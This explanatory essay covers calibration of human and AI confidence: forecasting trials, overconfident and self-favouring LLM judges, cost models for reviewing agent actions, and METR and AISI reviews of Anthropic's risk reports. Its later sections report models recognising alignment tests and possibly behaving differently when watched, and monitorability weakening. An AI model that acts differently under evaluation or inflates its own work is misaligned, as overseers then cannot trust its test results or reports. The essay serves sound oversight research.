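A reader's confidence in a model's answer can differ a lot from the probability the model assigns to it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people answers with explanations from several language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities, which the participants didn't see. The participants' estimates had a much higher calibration error on both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On multiple-choice questions, the models were already overconfident, and people were often highly confident in answers that were wrong much more often than they thought.

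Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues then reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, expressing doubt where the model was unsure. This narrowed the gap between people's confidence and the model's, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The rewording conveys the model's confidence even when that confidence is wrong. Someone who shared GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence after a coding task would have been 73% confident in changes that worked 35% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues used models that are now several generations old, so the size of the gap they measured may have changed. Its cause remains, since most people still see only a model's words.

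People can also misjudge how much AI has helped them. In METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

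Finishing a task did not correct the mistake, because nobody saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Similarly, an overseer judging whether an AI reviewer helped doesn't see how they would have done without it.

The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. METR reported in February 2026 that programmers who returned for a follow-up took about 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because programmers increasingly refused to do some tasks without AI, which kept those tasks out of the trial. The first trial is still good evidence that people's impressions of their own speed can be wrong by about 40 percentage points.

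### AI advice to human forecasters

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, the best-known trial of AI advice on forecasts, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant to consult. One group's assistant gave careful advice in the style of a superforecaster. Another group's was designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older model that gave no numerical predictions.

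Both assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. One question strongly affected the results, and without it the careful assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. This exclusion was not planned in advance, so the wider difference is only weak evidence that careful advice helps more than overconfident advice.

It is surprising that a badly calibrated adviser helped at all. Simple arithmetic offers one explanation. If someone averages two forecasts, the Brier score of the result (lower is better) is

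Average of the two scores − (gap between the forecasts)² / 4

Suppose a person gives an event a 30% chance, the assistant forecasts 90%, and the person settles on 60%. If the event happens, the person's original forecast scores 0.49 and the assistant's scores 0.01, an average of 0.25, while the new forecast scores 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the first two score 0.09 and 0.81, an average of 0.45, and the new forecast scores 0.36. The compromise always scores better than the average of the two scores, but it can score worse than the better forecast. Participants in the trial may not have averaged like this, and talking to a more capable model may have helped them for other reasons. With only six questions, an assistant that made extreme forecasts could also have scored well by luck.

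The trial predates AI systems that match professional forecasters, so the practical question now is whether a person can still improve on the AI system's forecasts. By the same arithmetic, averaging the two sets of forecasts improves on the AI system's alone if the person's Brier score is worse by less than half the average squared difference between the forecasts. When the forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, the person's score can be up to 0.02 worse and averaging still helps. When they typically differ by 5 points, perhaps because both have read the same sources, the limit is about 0.001, and even the best possible weighting would improve the forecasts little.

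People may also accept or reject advice according to whether they like it. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two commercial AI forecasters whether the number of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, which Alexander found reassuring. He then asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, enforced through cryptographic checks on data centres, which his political allies were putting money and effort into. The systems gave it 1% and 2.2%, and he disregarded those numbers because he thought the question was outside what the systems are good at.

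That is a respectable reason, since the treaty has no close precedent and AI experts did better than superforecasters on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. But it applies almost as well to halving the rate of colds, which has never happened either, and Alexander was content with the answer to that question. He admits that it looks bad to reject the forecasters the first time they seriously challenge his view of the world. An overseer who decided in advance which kinds of question to trust an AI forecaster on would at least avoid basing that decision on the forecaster's answers.

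Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, worries about what people lose when they accept an AI's forecast without thinking the question through themselves. Scenario planning brings experts and decision-makers together to think through what could happen, and Harford compares skipping it to having a language model write one's essay. He cites a finding by Mellers, Tetlock and the psychologist Hal Arkes that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarized. An overseer who is given only a probability such as 2% also loses a practical benefit, because working through how an AI agent could fail produces a list of things to watch for.

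### AI models as judges

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes that developers use AI models to judge other models' work, and that they use these verdicts as training rewards and to decide which models to release. If a judge's confidence is calibrated, developers can accept its confident verdicts and pay human reviewers to check only the uncertain ones.

Early results were encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that large models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the options of multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. Judging open-ended work is harder. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges' confidence significantly overstated how often they were correct. Such overconfidence can keep cases from human reviewers when their review is needed. If a case goes to a person only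 when the judge is less than 90% confident, a judge that always reports 95% confidence but is right 75% of the time will never send one.

Developers can correct a judge's confidence if people have checked enough of its verdicts, but they would like to use the same correction on new kinds of work. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) tests this by applying a correction fitted in one domain to another while keeping the judge and the answers fixed. It treats a bad transfer as a failure that can happen even when no one is trying to fool the judge. Such a failure can be severe. Fedorova and colleagues' correction nearly doubled the Brier score when they moved it from obscure trivia to exam questions.

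AI judges can also be biased towards their own work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, yet the models preferred their own output to better human work. This bias is a particular problem for oversight because developers most want AI judges for work that people have no time to grade, where nobody would notice the mistake.

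The bias doesn't always favour the judge's own work. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code changes 23 points higher than other models' changes, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own. Both were overconfident about every model's changes. A correction that uses only the stated number can't remove this bias, because a judge's "80%" means something different for its own work than for someone else's. The developer has to include who did the work as an input to the correction.

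### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose that reviewing an AI agent's action costs $1 and always catches harm, while each uncaught harm costs $1,000. A review is worth paying for whenever the chance of harm is above 0.1%. An AI judge estimates the chance at 0.05%, so the overseer skips the review. If the true chance is 0.5%, the overseer has saved $1 and accepted an expected loss of $5.

The judge's record may not show this. Suppose the judge gave each of 100,000 actions a 0.05% probability of causing harm. Of these, 99,000 were routine, and 45 of them caused harm. The other 1,000 were unfamiliar, and 5 of them caused harm. In total, 50 actions caused harm, which is exactly 0.05%. The judge's estimates would appear on a reliability diagram as a single dot on the diagonal, even though the judge underestimated the risk of unfamiliar actions tenfold.

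| Policy | Cost of reviews | Cost of missed harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing, as the judge's numbers imply | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Review everything | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Review only the unfamiliar actions | 1,000 | 45,000 | 46,000 |

Reviewing the unfamiliar actions lowers the total cost by 8%. But someone comparing Brier scores would hardly see a difference between the first judge and a second that gave both groups their true rates. The second judge's score would be only 0.04% better, because the many routine cases dominate any average.

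Scoring the unfamiliar actions separately would reveal the error. If their true rate of harm were 0.05%, the chance of five or more harms in 1,000 actions would be less than 1 in 5,000. But the overseer needs many cases. With only 100 unfamiliar actions and a true rate of 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that none causes harm. The overseer also has to learn of the harms without a review, which is likely for deleted files but less likely for a subtle flaw in a security program.

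The overseer must also recognize which actions are unfamiliar, but a rough filter is enough. Reviewing a routine action uses 1 unit of value and prevents an expected loss of about 0.45, so each unnecessary review loses about 0.55. The 1,000 useful reviews gain 4,000 in total, enough to offset about 7,300 unnecessary ones. A filter that catches every unfamiliar action is therefore still worth using if it also flags seven routine actions for each unfamiliar one. There is no gain if the filter misses the unfamiliar actions, even if it raises few false alarms.

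### Judgments about a new model's danger

Overseers judging whether a new model is dangerous don't have a large set of earlier cases to count. Companies instead write out an argument, and outside reviewers assess it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expresses likelihoods in words. It calls it "very unlikely" that severe misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is present unnoticed throughout a model's behaviour. Four lines of evidence support this claim. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training processes and an examination of the models' actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely".

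Whether four such findings justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" 35%, and that each is the probability someone starting at 50% would reach from that evidence alone. If the four are independent, multiplying the odds gives a combined probability of about 2%. If they all depend on the same assumption, for instance that tests would reveal a misaligned model, three of them add nothing and the probability stays at 20%. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so has a conflict of interest.

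Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was indeed low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. (They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.)

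A "low" result from a risk assessment method provides little reassurance if the method might miss a high risk. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that the method would give a "low" result 90% of the time if the risk were low and 60% of the time if it were high. A "low" result should then reduce the overseer's estimate only from 20% to about 14%. If the main reason to think a model is safe is its limited ability, that reason weakens as models become more capable.

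Anthropic has revised some of its risk ratings. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". The models had changed, so the earlier rating may still have been right. The earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons was more clearly wrong, because it assumed protection that was partly missing. Anthropic raised it retroactively after finding an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests.

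The evidence behind such ratings has several weaknesses, as the forecasting studies would suggest. Anthropic's earlier case that automated research posed very little risk rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR did not think the survey adequately supported that conclusion. In METR's own earlier trial, 16 programmers had badly misjudged how AI affected their work.

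Tests of ability can be too easy to show a model's limits. In June 2026 METR gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit to what the model could do, but couldn't find one. METR still judged the model unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it occasionally made mistakes and poor choices, and partly because there were signs that it was in line with the existing trend. Forecasters had also relied on trends before they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

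A third kind of evidence is that nothing has gone badly wrong yet. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR wrote that weeks of public use without major incidents had made it more confident. People give a popular model millions of tasks, so public use would probably reveal a harmful behavior that appears once in 100,000 tasks. It is much less likely to reveal one that occurs only in a rare situation, such as when the model has access to the computers that train its successor.

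Outsiders often can't see the best evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for the work, but in the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite unsure how to combine it.

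Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, and METR has no record of resolved forecasts on such questions that they could check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop on that basis. She points out that companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could verify or falsify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

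A related difficulty arises when a model recognizes that it is being tested. This was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in its March review. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let overseers catch an AI agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

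Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests. Normally an examiner could rule out any rate of misbehaviour above about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of cases and might have behaved differently otherwise, only the other 40 cases show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and they can rule out only rates above about 7%. Those 40 cases may also be unrepresentative, since a scenario that doesn't make the model suspicious may offer little opportunity for harm.

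The 96% doesn't show that the model behaved differently because of its suspicion. A model can mention that a situation might be a test and then do what it would have done anyway. Suspicion could even make a model look worse than it is, if it treats a scenario as a game and does things it would avoid in real use. To judge how well test results apply to ordinary use, researchers would need to know how often the model suspects a test during real work. If it does so just as often, suspicion alone gives no reason to expect different behaviour, but if it rarely does, nearly all the tests measured its behaviour under a condition that users will seldom encounter.
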